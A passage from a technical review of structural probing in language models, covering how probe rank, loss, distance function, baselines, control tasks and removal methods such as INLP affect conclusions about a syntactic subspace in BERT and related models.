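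The number of bits in the conventional probe is also uncertain, because it depends on how precisely one stores each weight. Cao and colleagues plotted the probe at 1 and at 32 bits per weight. At rank 1, the hidden layer has 1,536 weights, so it takes from 1,536 to 49,152 bits. The subnetwork probe did better even when the conventional probe was counted at 1 bit per weight.

A distance probe reads the vectors of an unchanged model, but dropping a block changes every vector computed after it. A subnetwork that parses well shows that the trained weights contain what is needed for parsing, but the intact model may never produce the vectors that parser relies on.

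### The trade-off in recent work

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have drawn a full frontier for a distance probe, but some recent work reports accuracy and simplicity separately. *PolyPythias* (2025), a study of fifty training runs of small language models, gives each probe one score for the information it extracts and another for how efficiently the vectors represent it. The tasks included syntactic dependencies, and the vectors were similar across runs.

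Other papers vary complexity only as a check. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) used probes to predict bracket nesting depth, some on inputs reduced to 8, 16 or 32 principal components and others at full rank with four strengths of regularization. On sequences longer or deeper than those in training, every probe did worse than always guessing the average depth, which a frontier measured only on sequences like those in training would not have shown.

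The same trade-off appears in research that intervenes on models. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studied causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network implements a given algorithm. Researchers fit a map from the network's internal vectors to the algorithm's variables, change a variable through the map, and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the map's complexity is unlimited.

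They also showed this in practice, using a task where the model must work out who receives something in a sentence with two names. A complex enough map reached 100% accuracy on language models with random weights. In a 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training, even before the model could do the task. One- and two-layer maps became perfect only later in training, and linear maps came close only at the end. The smallest map that works is therefore more informative than the accuracy of the largest one, which is also the reason for drawing a frontier. The paper, co-authored by *Pareto Probing*'s first author, Tiago Pimentel, concludes that the earlier debate about probe complexity "was never solved".

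Using only simple maps doesn't remove the problem either. *Parasite Features* (2026) found that even some linear maps can imitate a variable by combining features that have no causal connection to it. In their survey, Barez and colleagues recommend simple probes where possible, along with baselines on random representations. They also suggest using description length to analyse the trade-off.

*Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) objects that a trade-off between accuracy and complexity ignores the researcher's goal, which may dictate what kind of probe to use. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) addresses one such goal, finding out how much information a component of the model could use, and proposes giving the probe the same architecture as that component.

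For distances between words, a natural component is an attention head, which compares words after mapping their vectors to a smaller space. That space has 64 dimensions in BERT-base and BERT-large and 128 in Llama-2-7B. These numbers match the lower rank that Hewitt and Manning reported for BERT and the peak of the Llama-2 sweep. The match may be a coincidence, since both sweeps doubled or roughly doubled the rank at each step and powers of two are common in model design. ELMo has no attention heads, yet its curve levels off at about the same rank as BERT's. Sweeping models of the same width but with different head sizes would test whether the connection is real.

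## How the loss, the score and the distance function change the curve

The accuracy of a distance probe depends on its training loss and distance function as well as on the model's vectors and the rank limit. With the same vectors, researchers have raised UUAS by 11 points by training B with a different loss, and by 16 points in a two-dimensional probe by changing how it measures distance. Such changes alter the height of the rank curve. They could also change the rank at which it levels off, but few studies have checked this.

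### Training for trees instead of distances

The ordinary loss penalizes errors in every pairwise distance, while UUAS depends only on which links end up in the minimum spanning tree. Hall Maudslay and colleagues therefore trained B with a loss from the parsing literature, the structured perceptron. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, call the result the perceptron probe. For each sentence, its loss is

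(total predicted distance along the true tree) − (total predicted distance along the minimum spanning tree)

No tree has a smaller total than the minimum spanning tree, so the loss is never negative. It is zero when the true tree is the minimum spanning tree, no matter how wrong the individual distances are.

Which of two matrices of the same rank is better can depend on which of the two losses we use. For example, we can apply two new matrices to the earlier toy vectors for *Dogs chase small cats*. B₁ has rows (0.5, −1, 0) and (√0.5, 0, 0), and B₂ has rows (1, −0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0).

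| Pair | Tree distance | Squared distance with B₁ | Squared distance with B₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs–chase | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Dogs–small | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Dogs–cats | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| chase–small | 2 | 0.75 | 1 |
| chase–cats | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| small–cats | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

B₁ fits the distances better, with a loss of 0.22 against 0.44 for B₂. But B₁'s spanning tree wrongly attaches *small* to *chase*, so its UUAS is 2/3. B₂ recovers the whole tree, and its perceptron loss is zero.

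Hall Maudslay and colleagues compared the two losses on the final layer of multilingual BERT in nine languages, using at most 12,000 sentences for each. The perceptron probe had the higher UUAS in seven languages, by 11.1 points in English, but the ordinary probe had the higher distance correlation in all nine. One would expect this if the perceptron probe only separates near pairs from far ones, which is enough to find links but leaves the far pairs in no particular order.

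To test this, Hall Maudslay and colleagues replaced each probe's predicted distances with the number of links between words in its predicted tree. The gap in distance correlation almost vanished, averaging 0.0006 in the perceptron probe's favour. They tentatively recommend UUAS, since parsing researchers already understand it well and nobody has shown why the distance correlation should matter more.

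One reviewer objected that a loss built around trees can't show whether a probe found the trees "organically". Hall Maudslay and colleagues replied that the ordinary probe trains on the same trees, converted into distances. The reply seems right, since the tree can be recovered from the distances.

The study shows that the loss changes the best achievable UUAS, but not how it changes UUAS at a given rank. Hall Maudslay and colleagues chose the rank by random search, together with the learning rate and dropout, and did not report the ranks selected, so the two probes may have had quite different ranks. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell also searched at random, with ten trials per model and ranks anywhere from 1 to the full width. If the search drew ranks evenly from 1 to 1,024, the chance that a model's ten trials included no rank of 64 or less was about one half.

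The rank at which the perceptron probe plateaus is therefore unknown. It might be lower than the ordinary probe's, because a probe that doesn't have to fit long distances can use all its dimensions to predict the links correctly.

### Kernels and the order of distances

White and colleagues kept the ordinary loss and changed the distance function by using kernels, which measure the similarity of two vectors and can replace the dot product. For a kernel κ, the squared distance between x and y is κ(x, x) − 2κ(x, y) + κ(y, y). The dot product gives the usual squared distance, and other kernels give non-linear ones.

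"A Non-Linear Structural Probe" argues that its kernelized probes are comparable in complexity because they all have the same matrix B, and so the same number of parameters. A neural network would have many more, and its higher score might only reflect its size. The paper concedes that this argument depends on parameter count being a good measure of complexity.

The rank of the probe matrix B is not a very good measure of complexity for a polynomial kernel. A kernel of degree 2 measures distances in a space made up of B's outputs and all the products of pairs of them. When B has 64 rows and rank 64, this space can have 2,144 dimensions. Even with the extra dimensions, the polynomial kernel improved UUAS in only two of six languages.

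The radial basis function (RBF) kernel produced the gains in all six languages mentioned earlier, which range from 2.6 points (Basque) to 8.4 points (Tamil). Its squared distance is

2 − 2 exp( −‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² / 2σ² )

where σ sets the scale. White and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes at least part of its syntax non-linearly, but the formula undermines this conclusion. For a given B, the new distance always increases with the old one, so the order of the distances stays the same. The spanning tree and the Spearman correlation depend only on that order. An ordinary linear probe with the same B would therefore get exactly the same UUAS and distance correlation.

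The kernel must have helped by leading training to a better B. White and colleagues note that its gradient fades to zero as words get farther apart, so training concentrates on nearby pairs, much as the perceptron loss ignores the exact length of long distances. They also penalized the size of A, which may account for some of the gain. Either way, a linear map could have scored higher on these vectors than the ordinary probe did.

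White and colleagues report neither their probes' ranks nor a rank sweep, so their study measures accuracy but not how it changes with rank. *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More* does include a sweep. It reports a failed attempt to reproduce the kernelized probes and introduces its own, which apply a non-linear function to each mapped vector before taking distances. On BERT's last layer, the RBF version reached a UUAS of 69.71, compared with 66.65 for the linear probe. On BERT-large, the difference was only 0.67 points. The paper reports no gain beyond rank 64 or 128, the same range as in other sweeps.

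This is some evidence that a non-linear probe can raise the curve without moving its plateau. However, the RBF formula as printed turns each word into a single number, whatever the rank of B. Unless the code applied the formula to each coordinate separately, k does not mean the same thing for this probe as for a linear one.

### Curved space at low ranks

The number of nodes in a branching tree can grow exponentially with depth. A binary tree can have 1,024 nodes at depth 10. On a flat plane, a circle of radius 10 has a circumference of about 63, so only about 60 nodes fit around it at one unit apart. In hyperbolic space, which has constant negative curvature, circumference grows exponentially with the radius. With a curvature of −1, a circle of radius 10 has a circumference of about 69,000.

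Chen and colleagues built their probe on this property. They multiply a word vector by a matrix with k rows and place the result inside a Poincaré ball, a model of hyperbolic space in which distances grow without limit towards the edge. The distance from the centre to a point x is 2 artanh‖x‖, which is 2.9 at ‖x‖ = 0.9 and 5.3 at ‖x‖ = 0.99. They then apply a second, k × k matrix, which they call theoretically redundant and include for numerical stability. In effect, the probe is still one matrix of rank at most k with a different distance function.

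Like the ordinary probe, the hyperbolic probe fits squared distances, which reduces the advantage of curvature. A word at depth 10 should be √10 ≈ 3.2 from the root, and a circle of that radius has a circumference of about 74 in the hyperbolic plane and 20 in the flat one.

The difference at low dimension is still large. In two dimensions, on layer 7 of BERT-base, the curved probe reached a UUAS of 40.5 and the flat one 24.3, with distance correlations of 0.70 and 0.51. These probes also had to predict depth, which lowers UUAS. Both scored below the 48.9 obtained by linking each word to the next. At 64 dimensions, as reported earlier, the gap between the curved and flat probes shrinks to about four points.

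Curvature may not explain all of the 16-point gain. The two-dimensional probe gained 14 of those points, scoring 38.7, with a curvature of only −0.1. At that curvature, a circle of radius 3.2 has a circumference just 18% larger than in a flat plane. The flat probe may have trained badly in two dimensions.

At higher dimension, a flat probe can match the curved one. Chen and colleagues gave a flat probe two matrices with a non-linear function between them, and it reached 84.0 to 84.5 on BERT-base, against 83.7 for the curved probe. But it also gained about three points on ELMo's context-free vectors, where the curved probe gained nothing, so part of its improvement probably came from the probe learning the task. A recurrent layer in front of the flat probe had a far larger effect of this kind, raising UUAS on the same context-free vectors from 20.1 to 68.4.

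Chen and colleagues measured the plateau, which stayed at about rank 64. The curved probe's lead at low ranks can still lower the plateau rank under a stated margin, because less improvement remains at higher ranks. In the invented sweep from earlier, a four-point margin gives a plateau rank of 64. If a new distance function added six points at rank 32 and four at every higher rank, the same margin would give 32.

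### Matching the probe to an attention head

If the result depends this much on the probe's design, researchers need a reason to choose one design over another. As mentioned earlier, *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* proposes copying the part of the model that reads the vectors. In BERT, only the attention heads compare different words, so the paper's probe copies one. Two matrices, K and Q, map each word vector to 64 numbers, and the score for a pair of words is

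(Khᵢ)ᵀ(Qhⱼ)

The probe converts these scores into probabilities for whole trees, and training starts from random K and Q.

The paper estimates that an English sentence, 15 words long on average, carries 31.2 bits of information about its tree. The probe extracted 28.0 bits from BERT, 27.7 from ALBERT and 25.5 from RoBERTa, but far fewer from an untrained model. With K and Q forced to be equal, as a stand-in for the structural probe, the best result was 23 bits. By this measure, the structural probe underestimates what an attention head could extract. But separate K and Q matrices have twice as many entries as a single B, so the comparison doesn't hold parameter count constant.

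White and colleagues make a related argument for the RBF kernel. If all mapped vectors have length one, the kernel is proportional to the exponential of their dot product, which is the form BERT's attention takes when K = Q. The 23-bit result shows how restrictive the condition K = Q is. They also probe BERT's final layer, which no attention head takes as input. They argue that each layer adds only a small change to the previous layer's vectors, so the final ones should have much the same structure.

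In a rank sweep, the principle would determine k, because a probe that copies an attention head must have the head's width. The paper sets k to 64 for this reason and does not vary it, so it measures neither the shape of the curve nor a plateau. The 28 bits are an upper bound on what a head takes from the vectors. The paper does not claim that BERT uses them, and it leaves open how close the bound is to the actual amount. When the researchers built trees from the attention weights of BERT's own heads, no head produced anything close to a syntax tree.

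The syntax that BERT's attention uses may be spread over several heads. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) found that individual heads specialize in particular grammatical relations. A classifier that combined the attention weights of many heads with separate word vectors chose the correct head word 77% of the time. This weakens the case for using the width of one head as the limit. Each layer of BERT-base has 12 heads of 64 dimensions each, so together they can read all 768 dimensions.

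### Head widths and plateaus

The width of an attention head could still influence the plateau. A head compares words in at most 64 dimensions, so spreading the information for that head over more dimensions has no benefit. If one head used the tree distances, training might confine them to 64 dimensions or fewer.

| Model | Width | Width of one head | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 1,024 | No attention heads | No gain beyond 64 or 128 |
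| BERT-base | 768 | 64 | No gain beyond 64 or 128 |
| BERT-large | 1,024 | 64 | No gain beyond 64 or 128 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4,096 | 128 | Peak at about 128 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, relations described in text | 4,096 | 128 | Most of the score by about 32 |

ELMo also plateaus in Hewitt and Manning's sweep, which is the strongest evidence against attributing BERT's plateau to the width of its attention heads. ELMo has recurrent layers instead of attention heads, so something else must cause its plateau, and the same thing could cause BERT's. Any gain in BERT between ranks 64 and 128 would also go beyond what a single head can read.

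The Llama-2 match depends on a different probe, the polar probe, which adds a term for link types. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that this term made little difference to UUAS compared with an ordinary distance probe at the rank they used. But they varied the rank only for the polar probe, and the ordinary one might peak at a different rank.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the useful rank varies with the task, down to 2 for the relation type of ordered variables, while the head width stays at 128. This is compatible with head width being an upper limit, but not with it setting the plateau. The loss may also have lowered the ranks in this study. Diego-Simón and colleagues trained the probe on the rank correlation of the distances, so it only had to order them correctly, which can take far fewer dimensions than matching their values.

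The Pythia models could be used to test the effect of head width without training new language models. The 1-billion and 1.4-billion-parameter versions were trained on the same text and both use vectors of 2,048 numbers, but their heads are 256 and 128 wide, respectively. If head width sets the plateau, the smaller model's curve should level off at about twice the rank of the larger model's. The models also differ in depth (16 and 24 layers), so a small difference would be hard to interpret. Diego-Simón and colleagues have fitted polar probes across the Pythia family, but only at rank 128.

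## Whether a low-rank probe is reading syntax

Chi and colleagues used the term "syntactic subspace" for the directions that a distance probe keeps. But anything in the word vectors that correlates with tree distances will help the probe, including word order and word meaning. Part of the score could also come from training the probe. Researchers have tried to separate these sources with untrained models, arbitrary labels and nonsense sentences, though almost always at a single rank.

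### Untrained models and word order

Hewitt and Manning compared ELMo and BERT with four baselines that should not contain parse trees:

| Vectors | UUAS | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo's context-free word vectors | 26.8 | 0.44 |
| None (each word linked to the next) | 48.9 | 0.58 |
| Weighted average of the context-free vectors | 51.7 | 0.61 |
| Untrained recurrent layer | 59.8 | 0.73 |
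| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 |

ELMo's context-free vectors don't encode a word's position in the sentence. The weighted average halves the weight of each other word with every step away, so the probe can detect roughly which words are close together. The untrained recurrent layer also mixes neighbouring words. Hewitt and Manning found that the trees from this layer were mostly chains of neighbouring words with simple deviations, so much of its score of 59.8 probably comes from word order.

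The untrained layer has the same architecture as ELMo's first layer, so the 17.2-point gap between them is the fairest estimate of what training added. The larger gap between the untrained layer and BERT-large also reflects a difference in architecture.

Chi and colleagues compared multilingual BERT with a copy in which they replaced the attention layers' weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. Across 11 languages, UUAS averaged 52.9 for the randomized copy and 76.8 for the trained model. In Arabic, Farsi, Indonesian and Chinese, the randomized copy scored below a chain linking each word to the next, although its distance correlation was higher than the chain's in every language. The randomized copy and the untrained recurrent layer both keep the trained word embeddings, so comparing trained models with them measures only what the layers above the embeddings add.

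### A rank sweep on a baseline

Hewitt and Manning plotted their rank sweep only for the three trained models. A sweep on the untrained layer would show how much of the curve's shape depends on training. The table below adds an invented baseline to the invented sweep from earlier:

| k | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 60.0 | 70.0 | 76.0 | 79.0 | 80.5 | 81.2 | 81.5 |
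| Untrained model | 40.0 | 46.0 | 51.0 | 55.0 | 58.0 | 59.5 | 60.0 |
| Gap | 20.0 | 24.0 | 25.0 | 24.0 | 22.5 | 21.7 | 21.5 |

The trained model still plateaus at rank 128 with a one-point margin, but its gap over the untrained model is largest at rank 32. Beyond that, the untrained model gains more from each doubling of rank than the trained one. The improvement from 32 to 128 would then not be evidence that training had put syntax into those extra dimensions. If the untrained curve were flat from rank 16 on, the gap would level off at the same rank as the trained curve, and we could learn more about the trained model from the plateau.

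No published study appears to have run this sweep with a distance probe. The closest is Hernandez and Andreas (2021), *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, which projected word vectors onto d dimensions, trained a small neural network on the result, and looked for the smallest d that came within five percentage points of the best accuracy. For the task of finding each word's head, the smallest d was 13 both at layer 8 of BERT-base and with BERT's context-free input vectors, although accuracy was 81% at layer 8 and only 60% with the input vectors.

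For part-of-speech tagging, by contrast, an untrained BERT needed 14 dimensions at layer 1, while the trained one needed 5 or 6. So training can make a property more compact, but the comparison with context-free vectors shows no sign of this for head-finding, the task closest to recovering trees. These dimension counts can't be compared directly with a plateau rank of 64 or 128, because a network on top of the projection can extract more from each dimension than a distance probe can.

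### Control tasks under a rank limit

Another way to test a probe is to see how well it learns arbitrary labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave every word type a random part-of-speech tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorizing them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. If selectivity is low, much of the probe's accuracy on the real task may come from memorization.

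Hewitt and Liang limited the rank of linear probes on ELMo's first layer, and the number of hidden units in neural-network probes. The table shows the settings they chose, next to the defaults:

| Task and probe | Limit | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | None | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, linear | Rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Part of speech, one hidden layer | 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
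| Part of speech, one hidden layer | 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Heads, two hidden layers | 1,000 units | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |
| Heads, two hidden layers | 50 units | 92.8 | 89.8 | 3.0 |

(One sentence in the paper gives 45 hidden units instead of 10 for the part-of-speech networks, but the results table and another passage give 10.)

For part-of-speech tags, the rank limit made memorizing much harder and barely reduced accuracy on the real task. For finding heads, it raised selectivity by only 1.1 points and lowered accuracy by the same amount. The bilinear probe, which scores a pair of words by hᵢᵀAhⱼ, is the probe in this study most similar to the distance probe. Hewitt and Liang chose weight decay over a rank limit for the bilinear probe, and selectivity rose from 6.6 to 7.9. Dropout, which randomly sets part of the input to zero during training, raised it to 16.7 at nearly the same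 accuracy. There is therefore strong evidence that a low rank prevents memorization for part-of-speech tags, but only weak evidence that it does so for trees.

Hewitt and Liang's control task for dependency heads can't be used on a distance probe, which needs distances in a tree. The task attaches each word type at random to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last, and the result is generally not a tree. The random trees used with the orthogonal probe are closer to a suitable control, but they follow no rule that a probe could learn and apply to new sentences.

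Hernandez and Andreas also ran control tasks. At layer 8 of BERT, a probe needed 256 dimensions to predict random part-of-speech tags but only 7 to predict real ones. They concluded that low dimensionality is a property of linguistic features in particular. But the control task for heads needed 12 dimensions, about as many as the 13 for real heads. Hernandez and Andreas suspect that this control is too easy because it has only three possible outcomes. Even so, the result shows that an arbitrary rule about heads can be as low-dimensional as a grammatical one.

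Other researchers doubt that control tasks measure what they are meant to. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word like *love* can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the control task, so the best model for the control task simply memorizes. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. Its own probe reached 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. Word vectors encode which word they belong to, which is what a probe needs to look up a random tag, so high control accuracy can come from the vectors as well as from the probe.

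### Could the probe have learned the trees by itself?

The best evidence that the distance probe isn't simply learning the trees from the treebank comes from comparing low-rank probes with the baselines. On ELMo and BERT, a probe with 64 or 128 rows scores about as well as one with no rank limit, and far above the 59.8 that an unlimited probe gets from the untrained layer. The unlimited probe on the untrained layer saw the same training sentences and had more capacity to learn from them, so it should have scored higher than the low-rank probe if the treebank alone could teach a probe to find the trees. The difference must therefore come mainly from the vectors.

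The distance probe also depends less on its own learning than some other probes do. Hewitt and Liang trained their bilinear probe on the same kind of untrained layer. It found 79.9% of heads there and 89.7% with ELMo's first layer, a gap of 9.8 points, compared with 17.2 points for the distance probe. (The two probes are scored slightly differently, because finding a head also requires the direction of the link.) On the untrained layer, the bilinear probe's selectivity was −4.3, meaning it learned the arbitrary heads better than the real ones.

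Chi and colleagues provide further evidence from a probe that never saw the names of grammatical relations. When they plotted the differences between the mapped vectors of linked words, the differences still formed clusters that largely matched the relations. With the untrained model, many clusters instead corresponded to single words, such as English *for* or French *pour*.

These results make it hard to attribute the trees to the probe alone. They don't show whether the probe finds the trees using grammatical information in the trained vectors or other information, such as which words tend to go together.

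### Nonsense sentences

People can parse a sentence without understanding its words. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell tested whether probes trained only on ordinary sentences can do the same. They replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in English test sentences with pseudowords that had the right endings. *Dogs chase small cats* might become *Flinks drabe smulp tweels*, which has the same parse tree.

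The perceptron probe, which is trained to predict correct trees instead of correct distances, lost an average of 15.4 points of UUAS across the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. With BERT, it still scored 20.4 points above a baseline that used only fixed word vectors and positions. For the ordinary distance probe, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell compared the distance correlation with that of a baseline that always gives the most typical tree for a sentence's length. BERT's lead over this baseline fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, below the 0.584 for a chain linking neighbouring words.

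Hall Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that probes use meaning as well as syntax, but they make no claim about what the models know. The drop could be partly due to the pseudowords being new to the probes, and presumably to the models too.

*Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues, 2023) later avoided this problem by replacing content words with real words that appear elsewhere in the treebank in the same grammatical context. The study covered five languages and tested a probe that combines a 128-dimensional distance matrix with a classifier for relations. The share of correct heads fell by only 3.2 to 7.3 points on multilingual BERT, and by 5.4 to 12.6 points on mGPT, which processes text from left to right.

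The smaller drops suggest that unfamiliar words caused much of the loss in the pseudoword experiment, although the models and probes also differ. But if a replacement verb also takes an object elsewhere in the treebank, its vector may still help the probe predict one, so the drops may understate the contribution of word-specific information.

Neither study varied the rank, so it is unclear whether the dimensions a probe needs to reach its plateau carry grammar or meaning. Scoring every probe in a sweep on both ordinary and nonsense sentences could answer this. If the nonsense curve levelled off at rank 32 and the ordinary one at 128, the rows added between those ranks would mostly help the probe pick up familiar word combinations.

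### Word distance and depth

Diego-Simón and colleagues (2025) looked at which links probes get wrong in Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and BERT-large. Word predictability made little difference to these errors. This is consistent with the pseudoword results, because a surprising word in an ordinary sentence is still a real word that likely appeared in the model's training data.

The distance between subject and verb mattered much more. Diego-Simón and colleagues put adverbs between the two in simple sentences, as in *The dog slowly and quietly leaves*. A distance of three words lowered accuracy on the subject–verb link by about 40 percentage points. A single prepositional phrase could also cause errors. In sentences like *The dog near the cat sleeps*, the probe tended to link *sleeps* to the adjacent noun, *cat*, especially when both nouns were singular or both plural. This error was somewhat less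 common with BERT-large, which uses context from both sides of a word.

For links at a tree depth of 10, the probe did barely better than the raw vectors. But in sentences with nested clauses, the deepest subject–verb links were the easiest, because their words were closest together. Distance in the sentence therefore seems to matter more than depth.

Most links in a treebank are short, and Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that this biases the probe during training. The imbalance also means that the UUAS curve in a rank sweep mainly shows how many dimensions the probe needs for short links, some of which it could get right from word order alone. Long links, which require more than adjacency, contribute little to the curve, so it could level off while the probe was still improving on them.

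### Relations hidden in the average

Vigneaux and colleagues scored their rank-64 probes separately on each of 42 grammatical relations. The probes did best on relations with set wording, such as fixed expressions (*as well as*) and passive auxiliaries (*was* in *was eaten*). They did worst on links between clauses, such as the one between *cried* and *left* in *She cried because he left*.

Three properties of a relation explain 74% of this variation in BERT-base. Two describe the distance between the linked words, namely the average of its logarithm and how much that logarithm varies. The third is the diversity of the heads:

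H = −Σₓ p(x) log₂ Σᵧ Z(x, y) p(y)

Here p(x) is the share of the relation's links in which x is the head, and Z(x, y) is the similarity of the words x and y, from 0 to 1. If a relation has eight equally frequent heads, H is 3 bits when the heads have no similarity to one another and close to 0 when they are near-synonyms.

With the other two properties held fixed, each extra bit of diversity lowers the predicted score by about 8 points, and doubling the typical distance lowers it by about 17. Relations whose distances vary more score higher. These effects had the same direction in four other models, from GPT-2 to GPT-J-6B. Vigneaux and colleagues take the effect of diversity as a sign that the models' representation of syntax is not fully abstract, since an abstract rule should work equally well for any head.

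When the same analysis was run on a version of RoBERTa trained on sentences with shuffled words, UUAS never rose above 9.3, compared with 81.5 for BERT-base. A random tree for a 20-word sentence would get 10% of the links right on average, so this is roughly chance level. The effect of distance disappeared, and the effect of diversity became slightly positive. The pattern in BERT is therefore not an artefact of the treebank or the scoring method. Information about which words occur in the same sentence is evidently not enough for the probe to find the trees. But a model trained on shuffled text learns neither normal word order nor syntax, so the comparison can't show which of the two the probe relies on.

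UUAS is the average of these 42 scores, weighted by how often each relation occurs. In the development set, the six most common relations make up 57% of the 33,686 links, while adverbial clauses like the one in *She cried because he left* make up 0.9%. If the score for adverbial clauses rose by 30 points between rank 64 and rank 256, UUAS would rise by less than 0.3 points. That rise would be too small to notice on a plot of UUAS against rank, and a one-point margin would still place the plateau at rank 64.

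Because Vigneaux and colleagues used only one rank, they can't tell whether BERT's vectors lack information about links between clauses or whether 64 rows are too few to extract it. A relation with diverse heads might need more dimensions than one with set wording, in which case the plateau rank would depend on the treebank's mix of relations. Anyone who has saved the probes from a rank sweep could check this by scoring each relation separately. With 293 adverbial clauses in the development set, the standard error would be about 3 points, so a 30-point rise would be easy to detect.

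## Whether the subspace is compact: transfer, removal and redundancy

Even a probe that responded only to grammar would not show how much of the model's space encodes grammar. If 64 dimensions are enough to recover the trees, the other 704 dimensions of BERT-base might be enough as well. To find out, one has to remove the 64 dimensions and try to recover the trees from the rest.

### Sufficient and exclusive subspaces

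A subspace is sufficient if a probe can recover the trees from it alone. It is exclusive if no probe can recover them after researchers remove it. Removing a subspace means projecting every word vector onto the directions perpendicular to it, so vectors that differed only within the subspace become identical. The trees are stored compactly only if a small subspace is both sufficient and exclusive.

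A rank sweep tests only whether a given number of directions is enough for the probe to recover syntax. At each rank limit, the probe is fitted to k directions, and its accuracy doesn't show whether the remaining directions also encode syntax. Chi and colleagues therefore went beyond their evidence when they inferred from the plateau that the syntactic subspace is small.

In the random-direction model from earlier, a subspace can be sufficient without being exclusive. One could divide the model's 768 dimensions into 12 perpendicular subspaces of 64 dimensions each, and all 12 would be sufficient.

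### Transfer between languages

In that model, it wouldn't matter which 64 directions the probe used, but Chi and colleagues found that it does matter in multilingual BERT when they tested probes on languages the probes hadn't been trained on. The table gives average UUAS over the 11 languages. The last column compares each probe's gain over the baseline (the better of the untrained model and a chain of neighbouring words) with the gain of a probe trained on the test language.

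| Training data | UUAS | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| The test language | 76.8 | 100% |
| All 11 languages together | 74.1 | 88% |
| The 10 other languages | 70.4 | 70.5% |
| The best single other language | 68.5 | 62.3% |

On average, then, a probe that has never seen a tree in the test language keeps most of the gain, but the share varies widely between languages. The probe trained on the 10 other languages keeps 86% of the gain for Latvian, 51% for English and 32% for Chinese. Chi and colleagues call the subspaces "approximately shared". *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* overstates the result by saying that all languages share a common subspace for syntax.

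Chi and colleagues also compared the subspaces directly, using principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. For each language, they ranked the other 10 by the average of these angles and by how well their probes transferred. The average Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.78 with UUAS as the measure of transfer and 0.82 with the distance correlation.

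If every 64-dimensional subspace worked equally well, these angles would not correlate with transfer. The correlation is therefore good evidence that training finds directions that carry syntax better than others. It depends only on the order of the angles, so it doesn't show that any two subspaces are close.

Similar languages might also produce similar probes just because their sentences have similar word order. Chi and colleagues tested this with adjectives, which can come before or after the noun in French. Probes trained on languages that nearly always put the adjective first found 84.3% of the links between French adjectives and nouns when the adjective came first and 86.2% when the noun came first. Probes trained on languages with the opposite order found 86.6% and 88.1%.

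The probes are evidently not tied to one word order. But the distance probe ignores direction anyway, and a French adjective is usually next to its noun, whether it comes before or after, so a probe that only linked neighbouring words would also pass this test. A harder test would use a relation whose words are far apart in one language and adjacent in another.

If the subspace transfers to other treebanks, it is unlikely to be an accident of one treebank. But transfer tests only the directions that the probe kept, so it is evidence only about whether those directions are sufficient for recovering syntax.

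### Removing dependency labels

The best-known removal experiment on BERT concerns dependency labels, not whole trees. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses such properties when it predicts words. They removed a property from the final layer's vectors and measured how much worse the predictions became.

Their removal method is iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They train a linear classifier to predict the label from the vector, then project the vectors so that this classifier can no longer tell any of them apart. They train a new classifier on the projected vectors and repeat the process until the latest classifier is no more than one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label.

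Each round of removal counts as 41 directions, one for each dependency label. Elazar and colleagues needed 18 rounds, or 738 of BERT-base's 768 dimensions, to make the labels undecodable. When they hid the word that BERT had to predict, they needed 20 rounds. That makes 820 directions, more than the 768 dimensions available, so some must have overlapped.

Taken at face value, these numbers are evidence against a compact subspace. A distance probe needs 64 to 128 dimensions to recover the trees, but removing the label information requires erasing 96% of the space.

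One objection is that removing this many directions also destroys other information. When BERT could see the word it had to predict, the removal lowered its accuracy from 94.1% to 7.1%, but removing 738 random directions instead lowered it to 12.3%. Elazar and colleagues then added the correct labels back to the vectors and retrained the prediction step. Accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, and they concluded that the procedure had removed unrelated features along with the labels.

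In the hidden-word setting, removing the INLP directions and removing random directions both reduced accuracy to 4.67%, so the result doesn't distinguish the effect of losing the label information from that of losing nearly all the information in the representation.

### The number of directions depends on the method

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with two other methods. Mean projection takes the average vector for each label, subtracts the average of all other words, and removes the resulting direction. LEACE also works from these averages, but changes the vectors as little as possible.

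| Method | Directions removed | Label accuracy | Word accuracy | Word accuracy after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
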